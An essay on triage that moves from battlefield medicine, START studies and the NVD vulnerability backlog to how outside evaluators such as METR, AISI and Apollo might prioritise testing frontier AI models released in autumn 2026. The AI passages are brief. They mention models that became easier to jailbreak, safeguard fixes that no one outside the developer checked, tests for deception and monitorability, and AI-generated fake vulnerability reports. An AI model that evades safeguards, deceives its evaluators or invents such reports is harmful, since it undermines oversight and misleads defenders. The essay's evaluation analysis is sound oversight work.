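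In the example, someone who did not know which of the twelve men he was would have about a 73% chance of surviving under Keen's rule and 40% under Larrey's, so he would presumably choose Keen's. But Moskop and Iserson object that the worst-off casualties are arguably those with the gravest wounds and the poorest chances. A rule designed for their benefit would treat them first, and more people would die overall. Rawls also meant his principles for the basic structure of a society, not for triage decisions.

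The philosopher John Taurek rejected counting lives. In his 1977 example, one person needs all of a limited drug supply to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek would give all six an equal chance, perhaps by flipping a coin. Frances Kamm replied that the world is better if more people survive, and that a doctor who cannot honour every request for help should honour as many as possible. Most triage plans are consistent with Kamm's view. Still, Reid, a bioethicist writing about the Covid-19 pandemic, denies there was ever a consensus for putting the best medical outcomes ahead of fairness.

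Baker and Strosberg's history is therefore more convincing about Larrey than about 1917. Their warning about public scrutiny may matter more for AI review than the history does. An evaluator might have good reasons to pass over a month's most dangerous model, but it would have to explain them to people who expected that model to be reviewed.

### How often a quick look is wrong

Overtriage means giving a casualty more priority than his condition warrants, and undertriage means giving him less. The usual test for either error is to compare the first triage label with what the hospital later found.

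Most of the evidence concerns START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a method developed in California in the 1980s that is now the de facto standard for mass-casualty incidents in the United States. It lets responders with little training label a casualty in 30 seconds or less. Anyone who can walk gets a green label, for minor injuries. Responders then check the breathing, circulation and mental state of the others to choose between red (immediate), yellow (delayed) and black (dead or expectant). The training manual also suggests a blue label, between red and yellow, so that inexperienced responders don't leave anyone to die by mistake.

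START sorts casualties by their present condition, which makes it closer to Larrey's rule than to Wilson's. Robert Wunderlich, a physician at the University Hospital Tübingen, criticises current triage algorithms because they are based only on a patient's present health and not on the prognosis. Studies of START's accuracy mostly test how well people recognise danger, which is presumably easier than predicting whether treatment will work.

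The most informative study, *Does START Triage Work?* (Kahn, Schultz and Miller, 2009), examined a real disaster. On 23 April 2002 a freight train and a commuter train with 262 people aboard collided head-on in Placentia, California, and paramedics sorted the injured with START. The researchers compared the paramedics' labels with the hospital records of 148 patients. Patients counted as truly red if they needed one of six kinds of urgent intervention, such as a blood transfusion or help with breathing, within six hours of reaching hospital. Those who needed none of these but stayed at least 24 hours counted as yellow, and the rest as green.

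| Label at the scene | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |

The paramedics labelled 66 patients correctly, or 45%. They overtriaged 79 and undertriaged three, none of whom needed intensive treatment. Using START, they gave a red label to both truly critical patients. That is a sensitivity of 100%, but with only two such patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%.

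START still helped. The typical red patient reached hospital about an hour before the others, and if two patients differed in their true condition, there was an 81% chance that the worse-off one had the more urgent label. The overtriage probably did little harm, since the patients went to 13 different hospitals. Some of the errors came from paramedics misapplying the method. Kahn and colleagues found seven patients labeled yellow or red whose records noted that they had been walking at the scene, which should have made them green.

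Reported accuracy is higher in exercises. Kahn and colleagues mention a drill in which responders chose the right START label about 78% of the time. A scoping review, *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, describes a trial in Qatar in which 50 doctors and 50 nurses sorted paper and computer cases rather than real patients. The intervention group was right 90% of the time and the others 70%.

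Nearly all the errors at Placentia were overtriage, but other studies found serious undertriage. *Comparison of START triage categories to emergency department triage* (2015) looked at 21 patients who needed emergency treatment. START gave only 33% of them a red or yellow label, while the five-level scale that hospitals use put 95% in its top three levels. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a review of 13 studies, describes another test of START, on 100 injured patients, with 12% overtriage and 33% undertriage. The method's accuracy and the kind of error it produces evidently depend a good deal on the patients.

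*Management of mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review and guideline update, includes a much larger study that applied triage methods to the records of 195,709 trauma patients. START predicted death fairly well among those aged 16 to 64, scoring 0.80. This score is the chance that a method ranks a patient who died as more urgent than one who lived, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Another method scored 0.46. None of these patients came from a mass-casualty incident, and the researchers worked from complete records, without the pressure of a crowd of casualties. After an earthquake in Taiwan, *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* found that START and the local hospital scale each scored 0.709 at predicting which of 105 patients would go home from the emergency department.

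Professionals also make these errors in routine care. *Accuracy of Prehospital Triage of Adult Patients With Traumatic Injuries* reports that Dutch ambulance crews undertriaged 370 of 1,163 severely injured patients, or 32%. A programme to improve their triage lowered the rate to 27%, while overtriage stayed at about 20%. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* reports overtriage rates of 81% to 95%, depending on the hospital.

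The fourfold gap between the Danish hospitals' error rates and the Dutch crews' may partly reflect how the rates were calculated. The Dutch study divides the errors by all patients without severe injuries, whereas rates like the Danish ones usually divide them by the patients who got the high-priority response. At Placentia, 20 of the 22 red labels were wrong, an overtriage rate of 91%. Dividing the same 20 errors by the 146 patients who were not critical gives 14%. When true emergencies are rare, even a careful sorter will produce mostly false alarms. Anyone who publishes an error rate for sorting AI models will need to say which denominator they used.

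### Does overtriage kill?

Emergency services usually accept overtriage to avoid missing anyone who is seriously hurt. Trauma centres tolerate a rate of about 50% on ordinary days. Eric Frykberg, a trauma surgeon in Florida, has argued that overtriage is dangerous in a disaster, because slightly injured people fill the hospital and delay treatment for the few who are dying.

In *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, Frykberg and Tepas (1988) collected published reports on 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties. On average, 59% of the survivors whom responders hospitalised or evacuated were not critically injured, a share known as the overtriage rate. In the major incidents, critically injured survivors died at a higher rate when overtriage was higher, and overtriage statistically accounted for about 85% of the variation in that death rate. The study found almost no undertriage,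 but it did not count anyone who reached a hospital bed as undertriaged, so this result is weak evidence about the accuracy of the first quick assessment.

Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, repeated the analysis with ten bombings or groups of bombings and 1,880 survivors. Overtriage ranged from 8% to 80% and averaged 53%. Of the 294 critically injured survivors, 37 (12.6%) died. The correlation between overtriage and the death rate was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

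That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Eight of the ten entries predate the 1988 paper, so the second analysis is hardly an independent test. Some of the death rates also depend on very few people. After the Old Bailey bombing of 1973, one of four critically injured survivors died, so a single recovery would have changed the rate from 25% to zero. For the bombing of an American mess hall at Cu Chi in Vietnam, Frykberg counts one death among three critically injured survivors in his analysis but reports three deaths elsewhere in the same article. If all three critically injured men died, the correlation falls to about 0.63.

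Distance may also explain much of the pattern. The two incidents with the highest death rates, Cu Chi and the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, took place far from large hospitals. Responders had to evacuate nearly everyone, which counts as overtriage, and the critically injured waited longer for treatment, which made them more likely to die. At Beirut, six of the seven survivors who later died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Frykberg himself says overtriage is unavoidable in such places, and he reports a computer simulation in which halving overtriage from 50% to 25% did not improve the outcome.

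Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, simulated casualties arriving at trauma bays with operating rooms attached. More overtriage went with more deaths, fewer deaths or no clear change, depending on its cause. For instance, if sorters classify more casualties as critical and so miss fewer critical patients, overtriage can rise while deaths fall. In every scenario, the number of critical patients for each available treatment place mattered more than the rate of overtriage.

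Frykberg, Armstrong, Hammond and a fourth surgeon disagreed in a 2008 commentary, *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality? The Evidence Says "Yes"*. They objected that real casualties do not arrive in an orderly sequence and that few of them need an operating room. They added four attacks from 2001 to 2007 to the ten older entries. The newer attacks had fewer deaths for a given level of overtriage, and the surgeons could not say why, but they maintained that at some point the load must overwhelm any system. Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong replied that their model does show a link between overtriage and mortality when the number of non-critical patients grows, but that the link is not linear and depends on the number of critical patients per treatment bay.

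By the end of this exchange, the two sides held fairly similar views. The straight-line relationship has not held up, and nobody has shown that overtriage by itself caused the deaths after the bombings. It is still plausible that false alarms cause deaths when a hospital is already full. Reviewers of AI models could likewise handle many false alarms in a quiet month but very few when many models are released at once.

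Sorting casualties more than once may help more than sorting them perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues say that a single triage decision is unreliable even when an experienced doctor makes it, and that hospitals catch errors by reassessing patients at each stage. *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty* describes a computer model in which repeated sorting at 80% accuracy let trauma teams cope about as well as one perfect sort, although the teams spent less time on urgent casualties. The AI Security Institute's tiered testing has the same advantage, but only for models that the first, light test flags, because a model that passes that test by mistake is not tested again.

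### Carrying triage outside medicine

Some ethicists think triage should be limited to medicine. In 1983 James Childress published an article on triage in the intensive care of newborns, subtitled "The Limitations of a Metaphor". Winslow cites it for the point that triage is not just another word for allocation or rationing. Winslow himself doubts the wisdom of applying triage to problems far from medicine, such as world hunger, because considerations of total benefit may then crowd out loyalty, personal autonomy and fair distribution.

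The ecologist Garrett Hardin compared rich countries to lifeboats. According to R. M. Friday's encyclopedia entry on triage, Hardin argued that unless donors made population control a condition of food and medical aid, the aid would only make poor populations grow and eventually starve in greater numbers. He thought rich countries should protect their own standard of living instead. His critics disputed that the crisis was so near, and added that rich countries had helped cause the population growth by exporting modern medicine without the living standards that encourage smaller families.

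Hardin's proposal was as harsh as triage but lacked its safeguards. It did not meet Iserson and Moskop's conditions for triage, because nobody would examine the individual people whose aid was at stake. The shortage was also in dispute, and the people already in the lifeboat wrote the rule. These objections apply less to AI review if somebody examines each model and the developers waiting in the queue do not set the order.

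Winslow's concern about loyalty also carries less weight here. Triage requires a doctor to set aside what he owes the patient in front of him. An evaluator owes no such loyalty to a model, so making it wait a week for review does not betray it. Evaluators who refuse to adopt a rule would still have to review models in some order, just as Whitman's wounded men were treated in the order in which they happened to lie.

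The objection about autonomy is harder to answer. Triage officers do not ask casualties for consent, and evaluators do not ask the people who will use the models they review last. Moskop and Iserson suggest including ethicists and representatives of the public in triage planning before an emergency. Evaluators could do the same, although this would not amount to consent.

The expectant category applies least well to AI review. When a surgeon passes over a man he cannot save, the man loses little and others get the surgeon's time. If an evaluator passes over a dangerous model because its developer will ignore the findings, the evaluator's time may well do more good elsewhere, but the model is still released and can harm the public. The evaluator would still have reason to warn regulators and users that nobody has examined the model.

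## Sorting software security flaws when analysts cannot examine them all

Security analysts already sort software flaws much as surgeons sort the wounded, because researchers report far more flaws than anyone can study promptly. Unlike Larrey, the analysts can check later whether they chose well, because attackers leave traces when they exploit a flaw.

### How a flaw gets into the database

Someone who finds a flaw asks for an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public list that the MITRE Corporation maintains and the US government sponsors. MITRE or one of its partner vendors or research groups decides whether the flaw qualifies. The published record gives the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. Within about an hour, the record appears in the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)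 runs.

Analysts then add the information a defender needs to act on the record, a step called enrichment. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an analyst first searches public sources for more information about the flaw, then classifies the underlying weakness and scores the flaw's severity if nobody else has. The analyst then lists the affected products and versions in a format that software can match against an organisation's inventory, and a colleague checks the result. Scoring severity and listing products take up about 80% of enrichment time, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

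The analysts are contractors who generally kept up until their contract lapsed in February 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had also stopped contributing money, after paying about half the database's costs the year before. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Office of Inspector General calculated that this would have required analyzing about 6,200 flaws a month. A fully trained team doing nothing else could have analyzed perhaps 5,300, and NIST never exceeded 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

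NIST increased its output but still could not keep up with submissions. NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen 263% since 2020. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

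### NIST's rule of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse everything. It now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges or control access to data

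Every other flaw still gets an entry, but NIST labels it "lowest priority" and does not schedule it for analysis. It moved the old backlog into the same category. Only the first group depends on evidence about the particular flaw. The other two depend on which product contains it, a quick but imperfect proxy. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may not catch every potentially high-impact flaw, and users can request an analysis by email.

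The size of the present backlog depends on what one counts. In *nvd gives up* (2026), the security blogger Jericho recorded that 32,495 flaws were awaiting analysis on the day before the change and 3,255 on the day it took effect. Most of the difference had gone into the new "Not Scheduled" category, which stood at 123,755. By 7 May that figure had dropped to 46,788, the latest count in Jericho's *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026), where he asks what became of the other 76,967. Most were probably relabelled. About 94,500 of the original total were records that NIST had earlier marked as deferred, and it had announced that it would move these in batches to a category for flaws modified after enrichment. Without the deferred records, the April total is about 29,000, close to the inspector general's figure for December.

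The number has probably grown since. In May the inspector general expected reports for 2026 to pass 60,000. By 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Even at its record pace of 2025, NIST could analyse fewer than half of the 100,222 reports. It is now developing an AI agent to help with enrichment (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*, 2026).

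A rule for which flaws to handle first also needs a deadline. Throughout the backlog, NIST gave priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue but did not tell its analysts how soon to enrich them. The Office of Inspector General checked 226 of these flaws and found that NIST had not enriched 34% of them within one weekday. The inspectors considered that time limit reasonable because federal agencies have only two weeks to fix the flaws. NIST's process now specifies a limit of one business day.

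### Severity, likelihood and decision trees

NIST's rule determines which flaws its own analysts examine. Organisations that run the software must also decide which flaws to fix first, and there are three competing methods for doing so.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the oldest of the three and the closest to Larrey's rule. It scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow, but does not estimate whether anyone will try.

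The scores also depend on who assigns them. When the inspector general's office had pairs of specialists assess 69 flaws independently, the two agreed on every element of the score for only eight. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, since assessors who differ on one element can still reach similar totals. A worse problem is that flaws that don't exist can score highly. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that AI had invented 54 of the 55 flaws from a single source. They still reached the national database, and one had the maximum score of 10, so a defender who went by severity alone would have started with it.

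The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model uses the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions, any published attack code and the CVSS assessment, and its scores change daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not account for how much harm an attack would do or for the defences a particular organisation has in place.

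Researchers compare such methods by coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a method puts on the priority list, so a low figure means undertriage. Efficiency is the share of the list that attackers really exploited, so a low figure means overtriage. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which presents the third version of EPSS, gives these results:

| Method | Coverage | Efficiency |
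|---|---|---|
| CVSS, score of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, second version | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS, third version | 90.4% | 24.1% |

The comparison is meant to hold the amount of work constant, but the percentages imply that the CVSS list was nearly 50% longer than the EPSS lists, so CVSS caught far fewer exploited flaws for more work. The paper also reports that, to catch about 82% of exploited flaws, defenders would have to fix 58.1% of all published flaws (110,000) with CVSS, compared with 7.3% (just under 14,000) with EPSS.

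This test favours EPSS, which is designed to predict exploitation, while CVSS measures severity. It also counts every exploited flaw equally, whether the victim is a hospital or a hobbyist's website. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and a defender who has time to fix only a few thousand flaws will do much better with EPSS.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes it as a series of questions about the likelihood of exploitation, severity, current attacks and the exposure of the system. The answers lead through a decision tree to an action. A hospital might ask whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet and whether patients would suffer if it stopped. If all three answers were yes, the hospital would fix the flaw that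 day. A company that uses the same software for its canteen menu could reasonably wait. A software vendor uses a different tree because it has to decide which patches to write. CISA has supplied SSVC assessments since May 2024 as part of its enrichment programme.

SSVC has no single coverage figure to compare with the others, because the same flaw can lead to different decisions in different organisations. One of its questions is also whether attacks are under way, so a decision tree would catch most known attacks almost automatically. To test SSVC fairly, researchers would have to count only flaws that an organisation assessed before anyone exploited them, and state whose tree they used.

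Of the three, SSVC comes closest to estimating the expected benefit of review, because it accounts for both the chance of an attack and how much harm it would do to the particular organisation. Keen calculated benefit per hour, but none of the three does, because none divides by repair time.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

All three methods depend on defenders having some time to sort flaws. They had very little in October 2026, after AI-assisted audits found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

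Word of two critical PHP flaws leaked before the patches were ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On 20 October, PHP's developers warned the public that patches were coming (eSecurity Planet, *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near*, 2026). Someone published a working attack the same week. The patches came out on 21 October. Security agencies told operators to install them at once or take their systems offline (Kelly, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026). By then, several security companies had seen attempts to use the flaws (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026).

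Both flaws scored 9.2, so a severity ranking would have put them near the top. EPSS was probably of little use at first, because it needs a public record. But the order hardly mattered before 21 October, since operators had no patch to install and could only restrict access or go offline. Once the patch was out, according to InfoQ, they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. The database's analysts spend most of their time on its product lists, which are meant to answer the first of these questions.

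On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another flaw that would not get an emergency patch, which was a decision about priority. In November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) notes that one of them came from an incomplete fix in October.

### What AI reviewers can borrow

Severity alone is a poor guide to which flaw to fix first. Suppose one flaw would cost a company $10 million if exploited but has a 0.1% chance of exploitation, while another would cost $500,000 and has a 10% chance. The expected losses are $10,000 and $50,000, so the company should fix the second flaw first if the repairs take equally long. Defenders can get this order wrong by always starting with the highest CVSS severity score, and AI evaluators can make the same mistake by always starting with the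 most capable model.

Evaluators could also update their rankings daily, as EPSS does. A model that looked unremarkable on release should move up the queue if someone publishes a reliable way around its safeguards. The PHP case is also a reason to keep findings confidential until the developer has a fix, because an earlier leak helps attackers first.

The database's analysts sort flaws that somebody has already found, but an AI evaluator has to choose among whole systems whose flaws are still unknown. That is closer to choosing which program to audit, and CVSS, EPSS and SSVC offer little help with that choice. PHP is an obvious candidate for an audit because so many websites depend on it, and evaluators can likewise count a model's users before they know its weaknesses.

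### Checking a ranking against what happened

EPSS improved from one version to the next because its designers could compare each forecast with what attackers later did. The original paper, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), reported that defenders using a CVSS cut-off of 8 would need 1,652 fixes to catch 48.9% of exploited flaws, while those using EPSS would need 738 to catch the same share, or 55% fewer. Four years later, EPSS required about 87% fewer fixes than CVSS while catching a much larger share of exploited flaws.

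Such tests need plenty of cases. VulnCheck says attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which would be about 1,400 of this year's first 100,000. Severe harm from AI models is far too rare for such tests. If forty important models came out each year and one in a hundred caused severe harm, evaluators would see one case every two and a half years on average. Collecting ten cases would take 25 years, and the models would be very different by then.

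A successful AI safety review would also hide some of the evidence that it was needed. Thousands of organisations run the same software and some never install the patch, so attackers keep exploiting the flaw, and analysts can see from those attacks that the warning was right. A developer that repairs a model on its own servers repairs it for every user at once. No disaster follows, whether the review prevented one or the model was harmless all along.

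Evaluators could randomly select a few models that a quick test had put at the bottom of the queue, give them a full review, and count the serious weaknesses the quick test had missed. Over several release waves, they could use these counts to estimate undertriage without waiting for anyone to be harmed. The estimate would leave out any weakness that the full review also missed.

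## Outside evaluators during the releases of October and November 2026

Before a model's release, outside evaluators can examine only what its developer lets them see, so they may be unable to give a full review to a few models chosen at random. This limit mattered more than usual in the autumn of 2026 because several developers released models within weeks of one another.

| Date | Developer | Release |
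|---|---|---|
| 7 October | OpenAI | Update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 12 October | Meta | Muse Wonder |
| October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| By 9 November | Meta | Muse Ember |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The OpenAI dates are the dates of two safety documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a row because they are again one model with different safeguards. Testers therefore have one model's capabilities to examine and two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone may use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

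That makes six releases in about six weeks. The AI Security Institute's deepest tier of testing takes several weeks. If each release took three, a single team testing them in turn from 7 October would finish in February. Not every release needs that much time. An update of two existing models probably needs less than a new flagship, and a quick look might be enough to confirm that.

Chinese developers' open-weight models add to the queue, but access to them is less of a problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can test it without permission. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder. If Meta publishes them, evaluators can examine the model for as long as they like, but only once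 it is available to everyone.

### Ten working days with a model

METR's work for Anthropic is the clearest example of what outside evaluators can do before a release. METR mainly examines whether a model could automate AI research and development.

In June, when Anthropic was about to release Mythos 5, METR (2026) chose a minimal set of tasks that it hoped would quickly give an upper bound on the model's abilities. If a model fails the hardest tasks available, evaluators know roughly where its abilities end and can turn to something else. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It still misread some subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged it probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.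 But the tests did not produce an upper bound, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to get one by testing alone.

A quick test helps to sort models for triage only if some do badly enough for evaluators to put them at the back of the queue. If every strong model does well, the test puts them all in the same group and doesn't help evaluators decide which to examine first. The AI Security Institute's tiers have the same weakness because they also start with a light test.

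By September METR was relying more on what Anthropic told it. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR's own tests were secondary. They included an open-ended research project with a written report, and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had access to the model over 10 business days through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, and could also read the model's written reasoning.

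METR (2026) had a similar arrangement for Opus 5.5, again with 10 business days, and used five tasks. It warned that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies, or whether the model was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers intend. Someone told only that "METR tested Opus 5.5" could easily assume that it had checked both.

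Relying on the company's evidence has advantages, since METR could hardly have run 212 benchmarks itself in ten days, and an interview may reveal things that no benchmark measures. But evaluators who work from a developer's results have trouble noticing what the developer left out. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment of the risk from automated research. This agreement is weaker support than it seems if both assessments rest largely on the same data.

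METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 very soon after Opus 5.5. It dates its observations to 23 September, the day after Opus 5.5 came out, so work on the two models must have overlapped. It found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers can be checked. It based this conclusion, too, mostly on the training competition, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

Mythos 5.2 reached the public 47 days later. METR had examined an early snapshot, which it calls "Model 3 Early" in a later assessment, and a developer can change a model a good deal in seven weeks. Testing this early leaves time to act on the findings, but nobody outside the developer may have examined the version people use.

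### Tests that led to changes

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an earlier release of 2026, illustrates the drawback. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. But the AI Security Institute could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI had at least tested the fix. Still, the institute should have been able to check the model again after the fix, as a surgeon checks a wound after dressing it.

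SecureBio did test GPT-6.2 Astra a second time, because OpenAI gave it access before and after fixing the model's refusals. That access probably explains the difference between the two cases better than the testers' skill does.

In other cases it is difficult to tell what outside tests changed. OpenAI adjusted the point at which GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests after it noticed that the models had become easier to jailbreak. The system card passage on this, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), does not attribute the discovery to anyone outside the company. Anthropic, which ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself, says in general terms that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions. It sometimes gives them versions of the model that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

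Evaluators who triage models by expected benefit need to know how often developers acted on earlier findings. System cards would be more useful if they listed the developer's response to each outside finding and the date of any retest.

### A separate queue for each specialty

Four organisations do much of the outside testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, while METR and Apollo Research are independent. AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Even before 2025, AISI described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

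Anthropic reports that AISI tested how well Claude Opus 5 could attack simulated computer networks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, along with an alignment test by Apollo. AISI also appears in the November cards for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2, which came out eight days apart. Mowshowitz put the GPT-6.2 results under the heading "Misaligned!"

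In its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) not only preferred frontier models but also looked first for critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, which is Larrey's rule applied to risks instead of models. It then favoured areas where a government has special expertise, such as national security, and areas that other evaluators were not already covering. These considerations are closer to expected benefit, because repeating a test that somebody else is running usually prevents little harm.

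To avoid duplication, evaluators have divided the work by type of risk. METR examines research ability, SecureBio examines biology, Apollo examines deception, and AISI covers several areas. During a release wave, each new model may need all of these specialists, so each specialty has its own queue. Similarly, if a field hospital had one surgeon for legs and another for heads, adding a second leg surgeon would not help a man with a head wound. Evaluators who plan for a wave therefore need to know which specialty will run out of capacity first, which can't be determined from the total number of evaluators.

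Placing teams inside companies occupies some of the same evaluators for longer. Apollo's six people at OpenAI amount to 24 person-months of work for one developer over four months. METR has placed six of its staff at Anthropic, where they have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

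### Shared connections and expensive tests

Outside evaluators often have much less access to models than internal ones. Axios reported in July 2026 that several testers may have to share one connection to a model, with a usage cap. They reach the cap quickly and cannot finish a large test before the release.

The shorter testing periods that Axios described are a problem even for simple tests. AISI's light tier took only a few days to run, but one to two weeks including quality checks and the report. An evaluator who has a model for four days can perhaps run such a test, but then has to skip the checks or deliver the report after the model is released.

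Hard tests are also becoming very expensive. Many models now score so well on routine cybersecurity benchmarks that the scores barely distinguish them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, called this "a crisis in benchmarking". EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

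At those prices, a benchmark with twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model was tested. It would presumably also go out of date, because vendors would eventually find and fix the flaws. One leading AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper for the evaluator, but it would mean testing the model on other people's systems.

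A developer with plenty of money can run expensive tests on every model, but an outside evaluator may be able to afford them for only a few. The evaluator has to decide which models are worth the expense, and the cheap benchmarks that might have helped it decide no longer distinguish between the strong models.

### Ending a test when the answer is clear

Evaluators can get more out of limited access by running tests no longer than necessary. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that ends parts of a test once their results are precise enough.

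Evaluators usually decide the number of runs in advance. A benchmark with 100 tasks and 20 attempts at each takes 2,000 runs. If the model solves a task on each of its first ten attempts, the next ten will probably add little information. For a task it solves about half the time, the usual margin of error is still about 10 percentage points either way after 96 attempts, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 384. Since halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, it makes sense to decide which tasks are worth measuring precisely.

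As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true score, for the repeated attempts at each task and for the tasks as a group. The group calculation combines information from all the tasks but allows for differences between them, so tasks that stopped early do not distort the total. Testing stops when the interval is narrow enough or when further runs no longer change it. Otherwise, it continues to its planned end.

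Stopping early is most dangerous when a model succeeds very rarely, since a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. Suppose a model can carry out an attack once in 200 attempts. There is a 61% chance that it will fail all of the first 100, and an evaluator who stopped there would probably conclude that the model cannot do it. After 600 attempts, the chance of seeing no successes falls to about 5%. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

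AISI tried optstop on public benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and writing. The trials covered nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring (pass or fail, graded ratings and continuous scores) with three levels of performance. In every setting, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. With a 57% saving, an evaluator could fit 2.3 times as many tests into the same number of runs.

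Such savings could decide whether a test finishes before the model's release. If four evaluators share a connection that allows 1,000 runs a day, each gets 250. A test of 2,500 runs would then take one evaluator ten days, which is too long if the model comes out in five. With a saving of 57%, the test would take 1,075 runs and finish on the fifth day.

Optstop may save less in tests of the most dangerous abilities. These tests tend to involve long tasks and few attempts, and AISI acknowledges that a leaner test leaves fewer runs to cut, though each run saved may be worth more. Evaluators can try optstop with little risk by applying it to a finished test to see whether it would have reached the same score, or by letting it report what it would have stopped while the full test continues. They have to present the tasks in random order, because a run of easy ones at the start could otherwise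 skew its results.

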